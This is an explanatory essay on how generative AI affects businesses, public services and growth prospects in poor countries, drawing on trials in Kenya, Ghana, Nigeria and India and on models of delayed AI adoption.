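Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to find out which firms gain from AI, which surveys of adoption cannot show. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The owners' work included selling food or clothes, raising chickens and running internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and 53 per cent had finished college. Most earned monthly profits of about $15 to $340.

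The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free use of an AI business adviser on WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The researchers instructed the model to suit its advice to Kenya, so an owner who needed capital would hear about joining a chama, an informal savings group, rather than about venture capital.

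The other 318 owners received links to business training guides, which served as a placebo because earlier research had found that such guides have almost no effect. The placebo made it less likely that owners with the AI adviser would report better results only because somebody had offered them help.

Before randomly assigning owners to two groups, the researchers sorted them by gender and past performance to make the groups comparable. They surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards, and combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index. Ninety-seven per cent of the owners completed every survey.

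The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on the average business. But businesses that started below the median did nearly 10 per cent worse with the AI adviser than similar businesses without it. Those that started above the median may have done more than 15 per cent better. If a strong business had earned twice as much as a weak one, effects of this size would mean it earned about 2.6 times as much. The loss was 8 per cent in the 2024 working paper, so the main result changed little.

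The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. After Otis and colleagues corrected for running multiple tests, the loss was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.02), but the gain was not (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups was also significant. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, which makes it less likely that they found it by searching through many possible ways to split the data.

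They also checked whether the effect depended on gender or on how often the owner had used ChatGPT before the experiment. Neither made a clear difference, so unfamiliarity with chatbots probably does not explain the weaker businesses' results.

### Why the weaker businesses lost

Strong and weak performers used the adviser similarly. About 90 per cent of the weaker group and 86 per cent of the stronger group asked it at least one question. They asked about similar subjects and got similar advice, typically around two dozen suggestions each. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model on the questions, but it could not predict which group an owner belonged to.

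Weaker and stronger performers followed different suggestions. Among weaker performers without the adviser, 41 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger performers with the adviser were more likely to describe changes specific to their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in his internet café.

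A discount can easily reduce profit. Suppose a food stall sells 100 meals a week at 100 shillings each, and each meal costs 80 shillings to make. The weekly profit is 2,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price to 90, she earns 10 shillings a meal instead of 20 and has to sell 200 meals to make the same profit.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at picking good advice and applying it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the effect itself, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote about their businesses. The explanation also does not fit well with the finding that 55 per cent of stronger performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the share of weaker performers who had it. Such changes cannot be bad for every business. They may have suited the stronger ones better,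 or the weaker owners may have carried them out badly.

Weak performance may also reflect a lack of cash rather than poor judgement. An owner could pick a sensible idea and be unable to pay for it properly. Advertising costs money immediately and may bring in customers only later, so two months may have been too short to see the benefit. The experiment assigned the adviser at random but could not assign management skill, so it shows that stronger businesses gained more but does not establish exactly why.

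The results may already be partly out of date, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4. A better adviser might ask about the stall's costs before suggesting a discount, so the owner would need less judgement of her own. More training might also have helped, since Otis and colleagues gave participants only about five minutes. If the losses can be prevented, the adviser is good value. It cost a few dollars per owner, while training courses that raise performance by 10 to 15 per cent typically cost hundreds.

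Two newer trials could show whether the Kenyan pattern holds elsewhere. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes an AI mentor designed to help entrepreneurs in Kampala understand their customers and find new ones. In Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* is due to run until the end of 2026. The research organisation IPA says it involves 1,200 business owners and includes a chatbot they can talk to, so it should reach people who would struggle with written advice.

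### Set tasks and open-ended decisions

Several earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with AI helping weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies for customer-support agents. It raised the agents' output by 15 per cent on average, and less skilled agents gained most. Kanazawa and colleagues found that a navigation system for taxi drivers narrowed the productivity gap between high- and low-skill drivers by 14 per cent.

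National income is probably not the main reason for the difference, even though most of these experiments took place in rich countries. Most of the customer-support agents worked in the Philippines, which was a lower-middle-income country when most of the study's data were collected. Like the taxi drivers, they had a well-defined job. The agents' employer decided what they worked on, the customer supplied the problem, and a supervisor could notice a bad answer. The Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to work on, what to ask, which suggestion to follow and when to give up on it.

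Suppose, for example, that half of an adviser's suggestions would raise a shop's profit by 10 per cent, the other half would lower it by 10 per cent, and each owner follows one. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80 per cent of the time gains 6 per cent on average, while one who does so 30 per cent of the time loses 4 per cent. If nine in ten suggestions were good, as they might be for a routine support question, someone who picked at random would gain 8 per cent on average. Good judgement would then add little, and the people whose own answers were worst would have the most to gain.

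AI can therefore replace one kind of expertise while making another more valuable. In the call centre, it supplied what experienced agents knew, as the substitute hypothesis predicts. In Kenya, it supplied plenty of ideas, but owners still needed to know which ones suited their business, and that knowledge complemented the AI.

This distinction could favour rich countries even if everyone had the same AI model. A junior employee in a large firm has managers who choose her tasks and check her work. A self-employed trader has to do both herself, and self-employment is much more common in poor countries. Firms could narrow the gap by building tools for specific decisions, such as how much stock to order, instead of offering general advice.

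### Stronger firms in China

Studies that the World Bank reviewed found that AI raised firms' productivity in China, where electricity is nearly universal and internet access is good. They found larger effects for big firms, for firms that were already more productive, and in provinces with larger export sectors. These results imply that AI widened the productivity gap between strong and weak firms.

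An experiment could identify the missing input more clearly than the Chinese studies do. Exporting provinces tend to have skilled workers, good suppliers and demanding foreign customers, any of which could help a firm use AI well. Productive firms can also afford better systems. Still, the pattern fits the result from Kenya, a very different economy, and makes it more plausible that management and other business capabilities limit the gains.

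The disruption seems to be concentrated in similar places. A study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found that generative AI reduced demand for some workers, especially in entry-level and high-wage jobs in larger, more economically advanced cities. A less productive firm in a poorer province may gain less from AI, but its workers may also face less competition from it for now.

### Workers outside the formal firms

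In low- and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 per cent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half are self-employed. The Enterprise Survey therefore misses most of the workforce. Suppose the kinds of firm it covers employ 15 per cent of a country's workers, and a quarter of those workers are in firms that use chatbots. Such firms would then employ fewer than 4 per cent of all workers. (The 15 per cent is illustrative.)

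Informal traders may well use chatbots on their own phones, and small improvements in pricing or stock control could matter a great deal to people with very low incomes. But in the Kenyan experiment, the weaker half of participants did worse with the adviser, even though the participants were young, active on Facebook and mostly college-educated. A typical market trader has less schooling and less money to absorb a mistake, so she might lose more by following poor advice, though she might also ignore it.

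She could also benefit from AI without having to judge its advice. In Kenya, M-Pesa has used AI to assess the creditworthiness of people without a formal credit history, based on their mobile-money and airtime records, aiming to reach 18 million people. A trader can get a loan this way without knowing how the model works, though she still has to invest the money well enough to repay it. The model's assessments may also be wrong for people who deal mainly in cash, because they leave few records.

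Formal firms' use of AI will affect informal workers too. A supermarket that uses AI to cut costs might take customers from nearby stalls, or might expand and hire some of the stallholders at better wages. Neither the survey nor the Kenyan experiment measured these effects, which could matter more to most workers than whether they use AI themselves.

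## Clinics, schools and government offices

A market trader who never uses a chatbot could still gain from AI through her child's school, the local clinic or a government office. Some of the worst shortages of experts are in public services. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. The substitute hypothesis therefore predicts large gains in these services, while the complement hypothesis predicts small ones because the services also tend to lack institutional capacity, the ability of governments and public bodies to choose, buy, run, check and correct the systems they use.

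### A maths tutor, a pregnancy service and a monsoon forecast

Three randomised trials found gains from cheap advice. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp, in Ghana. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) tested an early monsoon forecast in Telangana, India.

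| | Rori | PROMPTS | Monsoon forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Rising Academies, a school network | Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit | Two research institutes, Potsdam and ICRISAT |
| Period | 2023 | 2021–22 | 2022 |
| Sample | 477 pupils, 11 schools | 6,139 women, 40 health facilities | 992 households, 200 villages |
| Gain, in standard deviations | 0.36 in maths | 0.06 to 0.09 on five of six indexes | 0.06 in welfare |
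| Cost per person | About $5 a year | $0.74 in total | No figure, but "very low" |

A gain of 0.36 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 to about 64th from the bottom. A gain of 0.08 would move her to about 53rd.

In five of the Ghanaian schools, pupils spent two half-hour study periods a week on Rori, which gave them short lessons, practice questions and hints. On a 35-question test, they answered an average of 5.1 more questions correctly in August than in February, compared with 2.1 more in the other six schools. The pupils using Rori also spent more time on maths, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice rather than AI.

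The result is less certain than it looks. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools to use Rori or not, but analysed the results as if they had assigned pupils individually. If pupils in the same school made even slightly similar progress (a correlation of 0.1), the true margin of error would be more than twice as large, and the result would be borderline statistically significant. About 30 per cent of Rori pupils also missed the final test, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The World Bank cites a review of six studies of AI tutoring, including this one, that found an average gain of 0.12. That average is safer to rely on than the Rori result alone, and it is still a useful gain for $5.

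The $5 excludes the cost of developing Rori and the wages of the teachers who stayed in the room to deal with technical problems. The teachers' presence may have mattered a good deal. In American trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the primary pupils left to use an AI reading tutor alone never opened it, even though the school had set aside time for it.

PROMPTS works on basic phones and provides scheduled advice and reminders, along with a helpdesk. Software sorts each question by subject and urgency and answers about 86 per cent of them automatically. Trained clinical staff answer the rest, at any hour. The service began as a checklist that health workers went through with new mothers at home. It moved to text messages because there were too few workers, according to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*.

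In the clinics that offered PROMPTS, 48 per cent of women had the recommended number of check-ups after giving birth, compared with 41 per cent elsewhere. The service cost 74 cents a woman, or about $10 for each additional woman who had the recommended number. The difference was statistically significant only after Vatsa and colleagues adjusted for the backgrounds of the women and the clinics. The women reported their own behaviour, and the trial was too small to detect effects on illness or deaths. PROMPTS also had no clear overall effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, which was one of its main aims.

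The trial tested the whole service, most of which is ordinary text messages, so it does not show how much the AI added. It also took place before ChatGPT, and its results do not cover the Swahili language model that Jacaranda has since built on Meta's Llama.

The Potsdam Institute produced the Telangana forecast with a climate-science method published in 2016, not with AI. The World Bank cites the trial in its discussion of AI weather prediction. The trial is still relevant because it measured the value of an accurate forecast, however scientists produce it.

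Farmers received a forecast about 40 days ahead of when the monsoon would probably arrive. Those who had expected it earlier than forecast planted 22 per cent less land than similar farmers without the forecast, and those who had expected it later planted 21 per cent more. Spending on food rose by an average of 7 per cent, or about 93 cents per person a month. Flooding that the forecast did not cover destroyed some of the extra crops, so farm profits did not follow the same pattern.

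Farmers also had to trust whoever delivered the forecast. Researchers delivered it in person with ICRISAT, a respected crop research institute based in India. Fewer than 10 per cent of farmers there get weather information from the government or its farm advisers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India*. Text messages are far cheaper than visits but may be less convincing. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot that sent seasonal rainfall forecasts by text to 8.6 million Indian farmers. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. If these forecasts are as accurate as the Potsdam forecast and farmers believe them, the total gain could be very large.

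### A second opinion for Nigerian health workers

AI advice for health workers has a weaker record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient before rating both versions of the plan. In 491 visits, the physician could not know which version the AI had influenced.

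The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's choice as towards it. Workers followed about a third of these recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

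The model's recommendations led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infections and anaemia that turned out negative. The recommendations did not significantly increase the number of cases the workers would have found.

Three academic physicians who read only the written notes preferred the plans revised with AI. The AI seems to have improved the notes but not the care, which is a reason to doubt the many studies of medical AI that rely on reviewing notes. Similarly, in a Kenyan trial that the World Bank cites, AI improved record-keeping and adherence to guidelines but did not significantly improve patients' health.

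The Kano study was a hard test because in 77 per cent of visits the health worker would normally have referred the patient to a physician. It also used a model from early 2025 at the latest, and current models are far more capable. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with a newer model. A review that the World Bank cites screened nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 of them tested a tool for front-line staff with real patients in a low-resource setting and measured its effect on health, quality of care or cost.

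A better model would solve only part of the problem, because the model receives only what the health worker writes down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but not enough to close most of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. They conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries.

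### Eye scans in dark and bright rooms

In Thailand, a Google eye-screening tool rejected more than 20 per cent of the images nurses took. The tool was an image classifier from 2018–19, not a language model. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) examined its use in 11 clinics. Only two had a dedicated room that staff could darken. Darkness widens the pupil, which gives a clearer photograph. If the tool rejected an image, the nurse had to refer the patient to a specialist, often at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong.

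Later results suggest that clinics can overcome such problems. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) tested the system in Thailand's national screening programme and found that it detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for specialists who read the same images. The World Bank reports that AI screening let clinics in Bangladesh see 39.5 per cent more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral when they got an immediate result from the AI than when they had to wait for a person to read the image.

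### Tools built for other settings

The Nigerian and Thai tools both did well on the material developers had used to test such systems and worse on what a clinic could supply. Google had trained its model on clear photographs. Language models do well on medical exam questions, which include all the facts needed for an answer, but a busy health worker's notes may leave out the most important symptom.

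Good medical advice from an AI model also depends on information about local disease patterns. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people with a fever have malaria in the rainy season and 4 do in the dry season. A model without this information would give the same advice in both seasons. The World Bank suggests that a lack of local and seasonal information was one reason for the mixed results in Kano.

Designing a tool for its setting helps but is not enough. Rising Academies built Rori and ran it in its own schools, and Jacaranda tried out its messages with the women who would receive them. But Abaluck and colleagues also piloted their tool extensively, and wrote its instructions partly to avoid excessive testing of patients. A more important difference may be how much users had to judge for themselves. A pupil can try Rori's hint and see whether it leads to the right answer. The health workers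 in Kano had to pick the good suggestions from several plausible ones, much like the Kenyan business owners who used an AI adviser.

The successful projects were also held to less demanding standards. Vatsa and colleagues relied on what women said in phone surveys, while the researchers in Kano used laboratory results and the judgment of a physician who had seen the patient. The Kano tool would have looked successful if the researchers had judged it by its users' opinions.

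An accurate AI tool can still be poor value in some settings. The World Bank describes an Indian assessment that found AI cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis. In Nigerian health camps, adding portable X-ray machines with AI to a symptom check identified only eight more cases and raised costs significantly. The Indian clinics already had the X-rays, while in Nigeria the machines and software licences were major costs.

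### Records, contracts and complaints

AI4D's *Getting to scale* notes that far more health projects show promise as pilots than achieve lasting national use. During a pilot, a research team can replace a broken phone or chase a missing record, but a ministry running a tool nationwide needs staff and a budget for this work every year.

Kenya's courts show the value of putting records in order first. Officials used to arrange mediation by phone and spreadsheet, and finding a mediator could take ten days. The courts moved their cases onto a digital platform, and the data showed where the bottlenecks were. Researchers then helped them add an algorithm that immediately suggests a mediator, but officials make the final decision. Most cases now get a mediator within a day, according to the World Bank.

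For the 2026 World Development Report, the World Bank asked governments what limits their use of AI. For public-facing services, the main obstacles were a lack of skills among citizens and staff, poor connectivity and weak support for local languages. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income countries that responded called language an important barrier. For internal work such as forecasting and audits, the most common obstacles were the quality and availability of data. Only 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries answered the questions about public-facing services. Governments without anyone responsible for digital policy were probably less likely to reply, so the survey may understate the problem.

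People can miss out on help when records about them are missing. In Bangladesh, researchers used machine learning on mobile-phone records to identify the poorest 21 per cent of households for cash payments. The method found only 32 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for a survey of household possessions and 21 per cent for a random draw. The researchers could not match 6 per cent of households to any phone records. Phone data had been more useful in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government had to pay people quickly and had no good register of the poor.

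Buying AI is hard for a ministry with no one who can check a supplier's claims. A supplier may offer a free pilot and then become difficult to replace once the ministry's data and routines depend on its system. A contract can reduce this risk by giving the ministry the right to take its data elsewhere, but the ministry needs someone who knows to ask for that right.

Officials need ways to find mistakes after a service launches. PROMPTS asks women about the care they received and passes the combined answers to health facilities and managers. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of a Digital Health Platform on Maternal and Newborn Care* describes this feedback channel as anonymous. The feedback could reveal a clinic that skips examinations. It would be less useful for finding wrong medical advice from PROMPTS itself, because a woman who gets a confident but mistaken reply may never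 learn that it was wrong. Someone with medical training has to check a sample of the replies.

### What a national AI strategy measures

By one count, only one of the 25 low-income countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026. The number depends on definitions, since some governments publish a "policy" instead, as Rwanda did in 2023. It is also a poor measure of capacity. In Kenya, for example, PROMPTS had enrolled more than 750,000 women by November 2021, over three years before the country published its AI strategy.

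A strategy can settle which ministry is in charge and show donors what the government wants. But a government can hire consultants to write one without gaining any ability to carry it out. In *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?*, Rethink Priorities (2026) warns of "isomorphic mimicry", in which governments adopt the outward form of good administration without the substance. Better measures of capacity would be the share of clinics with usable digital records, the time it takes to repair a failed system, and the share of complaints that lead to a correction.

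### Do weak institutions slow AI down or speed it up?

Rethink Priorities argues that AI tools need strong institutions to be useful and cannot create them. Software that finds unpaid taxes will raise little money if officials dare not collect from powerful people. Where rulers face few limits, AI could worsen government by making surveillance cheaper. On this view, countries with weak institutions will gain less from AI than others, and it may harm some of them.

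Björkegren points out that weak institutions can also mean fewer obstacles to adopting AI. Rich countries have many laws and professional bodies designed around human experts. A proposed law in New York, for example, would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence. Poorer countries have fewer such rules and smaller professions to resist change, and surveys suggest their people are more optimistic about AI. Their governments could write new rules for AI instead of adapting old ones. In Kenya, 90 per cent of people settle disputes outside the formal courts, so a good AI mediator might spread faster there than in a country with many lawyers.

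Having few rules can speed adoption, but adoption brings gains only if the tool works. In Kano, health workers were happy with an AI system that did little for their patients. A clinic network that didn't have to test the system could easily have bought it for every site. Licensing rules protect professionals' incomes, but they also force somebody to ask whether advice is safe.

Medical advice from an AI system should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which may be none. If the system gives good advice 90 per cent of the time and the nearest doctor is a day's travel away, banning it could do more harm than allowing it. The case for allowing AI is strongest for low-risk advice and for tools that pass difficult questions to a person, as PROMPTS does. It is weaker for decisions that people cannot refuse, such as who receives a cash payment.

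Harm is also more likely to go uncorrected where institutions are weak. Björkegren asks what happens when medical AI makes a mistake in a country with few ways to pursue malpractice. Even strong institutions can be slow to correct harm. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system in the Netherlands wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, disproportionately from migrant families. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the failure, and the government resigned in 2021. In a country without independent courts, journalists or an active parliament, the system might have kept running.

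Countries could keep some of the speed and reduce the risk by allowing new tools for a limited period, provided an independent body tests them and can switch them off. This requires much less capacity than full licensing, but more than some governments have.

### Paying for AI or for basic administration

In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that heavily indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industrial policies and often measure the full costs of those policies poorly. He thinks they would do better to improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI. This is a strong argument against subsidising a national model or data centre, but it applies less to a service that costs 74 cents a person.

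Spending $5 per child on an AI tutor would take about 9 per cent of the roughly $55 a year that low-income countries spend on each child's education. If the money came from textbooks or teachers' pay, pupils could end up worse off. The evidence for basic spending can also be stronger. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which adding one physician to a Nigerian public clinic significantly improved both the quality of care and patients' health. A physician costs far more than a software licence, but the licence did not bring these improvements in Kano.

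Spending on records, staff training and procurement is safer than spending on a particular AI tool, because it is useful even if the tool disappoints. But governments can start using AI before that work is finished. The World Bank reports that a machine-learning tool for managing medical supplies in Sierra Leone increased access to essential medicines by 19 per cent. A small central team can run such a tool, so the government does not have to train every nurse or put a new device in every clinic, though clinics do have to report how much medicine they have left.

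## What a delay in adoption would cost poor countries

The cost of adopting AI late depends on how fast AI makes other countries grow. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that a ten-year delay could leave incomes in poor countries at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. Rafael Latham-Proença, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote it, assumes that AI and robots will eventually do almost all work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assumes far weaker effects from AI and projects that rich countries will pull ahead by only a few per cent over a decade.

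### The same delay at different growth rates

Suppose one country's income follows the same path as another's, ten years behind. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, the leading country is 1.2 times as rich as the other (1.02 to the power 10). If they grow by 18 per cent, it is 5.2 times as rich. Latham-Proença compares this to a bicycle race, in which a rider 30 seconds behind falls further back in metres when the race heads downhill, even if the gap in time stays the same.

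His main calculation compares poor countries with themselves. On one path, extra growth from AI reaches them immediately, and on the other it arrives D years late. Their ordinary growth is the same on both paths and cancels out, which leaves

income without the delay ÷ income with the delay = e^(B × D)

where B is the extra growth that AI eventually brings. If AI raises growth from 2 to 18 per cent, B is 0.16, and a ten-year delay gives e^1.6, or 4.95.

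### Where 18 per cent growth comes from

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (AL/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

where f is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. Dividing K by f spreads the machines evenly over their tasks, and dividing AL by 1 − f does the same for workers.

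If machines do 40 per cent of tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by 32 per cent, because people still have to do the rest. If machines do 90 per cent of tasks, doubling their number raises output by 87 per cent. If they do every task, output doubles, and the economy can keep using machines to build more machines without running short of workers. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, finds that fully automating production would sharply raise growth across a wide range of models.

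The 18 per cent figure comes from a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In their fully automated economy, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and people invest 56 per cent of output. Growth is therefore 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 per cent. These numbers rest on assumptions, and nobody has good data on how productive such machines would be. If each dollar of machines produced 30 cents a year instead, people in the same model would invest 60 per cent of output and growth would be 8 per cent.

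Latham-Proença assumes that automation in rich countries follows an S-shaped curve and takes 15 years. He allows a few years for software and roughly another decade for factories, power supplies, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

### The central estimate

The estimate covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, whose average income is about $4,200. The equations imply that their average income after 25 years would be roughly $108,000 without the delay and $22,000 with it. Even with the delay, average income would grow by nearly 7 per cent a year, reaching about five times its current level.

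The lost income over 25 years, discounted at 4 per cent a year, totals about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 times the world's current annual output. Shortening the delay from ten years to nine would be worth $42.6 trillion. Coefficient Giving also expresses this one-year gain as 115 million lives saved. That figure converts income into lives by valuing a 1 per cent rise in one person's income for a year at $500 and a life at $3.3 million, and is not a forecast of deaths.

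The first few years of delay do the most damage. By the same welfare measure, a 5-year delay does 60 per cent as much damage as a 10-year delay, and a 20-year delay does only 23 per cent more than a 10-year delay. This is partly because the calculation stops after 25 years, when a country 20 years behind has barely begun to benefit.

The model doesn't determine what happens after that. If AI keeps growth high everywhere, the fivefold loss becomes permanent. If the boost is temporary, the delayed countries eventually catch up, but their people will have spent decades with lower incomes than they could have had.

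### Low wages and expensive machines

In the model, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machines get cheaper everywhere at the same rate, so the delay depends on how long they take to overcome a poor country's cost disadvantage:

D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. The cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine costs to labour costs in the poor country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. If machine costs halve every three years and the disadvantage is tenfold, the delay D is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years, because a tenfold fall in costs takes 3.32 halvings.

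Latham-Proença gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer loses $48,000. On wages alone, Lilongwe's disadvantage is 32.5-fold and the delay in adoption is 15 years. But if the worker in Lilongwe gets a third as much done as the one in Seattle, the same amount of work costs $6,000, and the delay falls to about ten years.

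Infrastructure accounts for only part of the delay. A machine can be more expensive to use in a poor country because of unreliable power, high interest rates, tariffs, a shortage of foreign currency or a lack of engineers. Nobody has measured how much of the delay comes from these obstacles and how much from low wages, but suppose, for illustration, that the obstacles together make machines twice as expensive and that labour is five times cheaper. Removing all the obstacles would then shorten the delay from ten years to seven, and the remaining seven years would come from low wages.

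The $42.6 trillion is the value of adopting a year earlier at no extra cost, so not every way of shortening the delay is worth paying for. Better power or lower tariffs could bring adoption forward cheaply, but subsidizing $50,000 robots to replace $2,000 workers would waste most of the money.

### Would the delay really be constant?

The historical support for a ten-year delay comes from Comin and Mestieri's data, in which the internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poor countries use new technologies less intensively at first.

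A permanent gap in how much countries automate would be worse than a delay. If poor countries automated only half of the remaining tasks and rich countries automated all of them, growth in the model would settle about ten percentage points lower in the poor countries, and the income gap would double roughly every seven years. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the post, pointed out that many countries have never fully adopted electricity or computers. Latham-Proença accepts that his assumption of an eventual full catch-up is probably too optimistic.

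The delay could also be shorter than ten years. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would fall to five years. Automation in rich countries would take half as long too, so a very fast takeoff and a very long delay are unlikely to happen together. AI could also replace some missing expertise, for example by helping a Nigerian firm run a chemical plant with too few chemical engineers. Latham-Proença doubts that this would outweigh low wages and expensive machines.

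The formula also assumes that rich and poor countries have the same mix of tasks, but *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) suggests that they don't. Of the tasks that technology could automate, AI plays a material part in about 35 per cent in the poorest countries and more than 70 per cent in the richest. In low-income countries, more than half of these automatable tasks need only software that follows fixed rules. Such software has existed for decades, so something other than a lack of AI must be stopping firms from automating them.

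### If machines cannot do everything

Full automation is the most important assumption. Latham-Proença acknowledges that his argument becomes much weaker if robots can't do most physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in the physical goods that still need people to make them.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but they think economic growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable because firms take time to adopt new technology, most work is physical, and people spend more on whatever remains scarce. If software became almost free, for example, it would make up a smaller share of spending, and improving it further would add less to growth.

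The table uses the delay formula to show, for different growth rates, how many times higher incomes in poor countries would eventually be without the delay.

| Growth in rich countries after the takeoff | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 per cent (middle of Moll and Imas's range) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7.7 per cent (half of remaining tasks automated) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
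| 12.1 per cent (three-quarters automated) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18 per cent (all automated) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

At 4.5 per cent growth, a ten-year delay would still cost poor countries about a fifth of their potential income, which is a large loss but far less than four-fifths.

Partial automation might raise growth by more than the table suggests. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, the world economy grows by 12 per cent a year when machines do 40 per cent of tasks. Latham-Proença's formula gives about 6 per cent when machines have taken over 40 per cent of the work people do now. The effect of automation on growth is therefore almost as uncertain as the amount of automation.

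### The IMF's projections

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies. *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (IMF, 2024) lists the index's four components: digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The index is a simple average of the four, so a high score for regulation can offset a low score for infrastructure. In Kremer's model, by contrast, one very weak input would reduce the value of all the others.

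Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, use the index to project each region's productivity gain over ten years. They scale a benchmark gain by

preparedness × AI exposure × access

where access is a region's ability to get chips, data and models. The United States has the highest preparedness score, 0.77, and low-income countries the lowest, 0.35. With about 60 and 26 per cent of jobs exposed to AI, and full access in both, the direct productivity gain in low-income countries would be only about a fifth of the American one.

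When the researchers put these gains into a model of the world economy with trade and investment, world output rises by nearly 4 per cent over the decade in their more optimistic scenario. According to a column on the study published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, output rises by 5.4 per cent in the United States (5.6 per cent in the working paper), 3.0 to 3.5 per cent in emerging markets and 2.7 per cent in low-income countries. Low-income countries thus get half the American gain instead of a fifth, probably because some of the benefit reaches them through trade and investment.

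If other emerging markets and low-income countries had only half the access to AI that rich countries and China have, the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparedness would narrow the gap but not close it.

These projections can't test the complement hypothesis, because their formula assumes it. The formula multiplies by preparedness, so well-prepared countries necessarily gain more, and it has no term through which a shortage of experts could raise the gain. Actual growth data offer some support for this approach. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 industries in 56 economies and found that generative AI's short-run effect on growth varied with industry mix and preparedness. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (OECD, 2025) also projects smaller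 gains for poorer countries, because they have few knowledge-intensive services.

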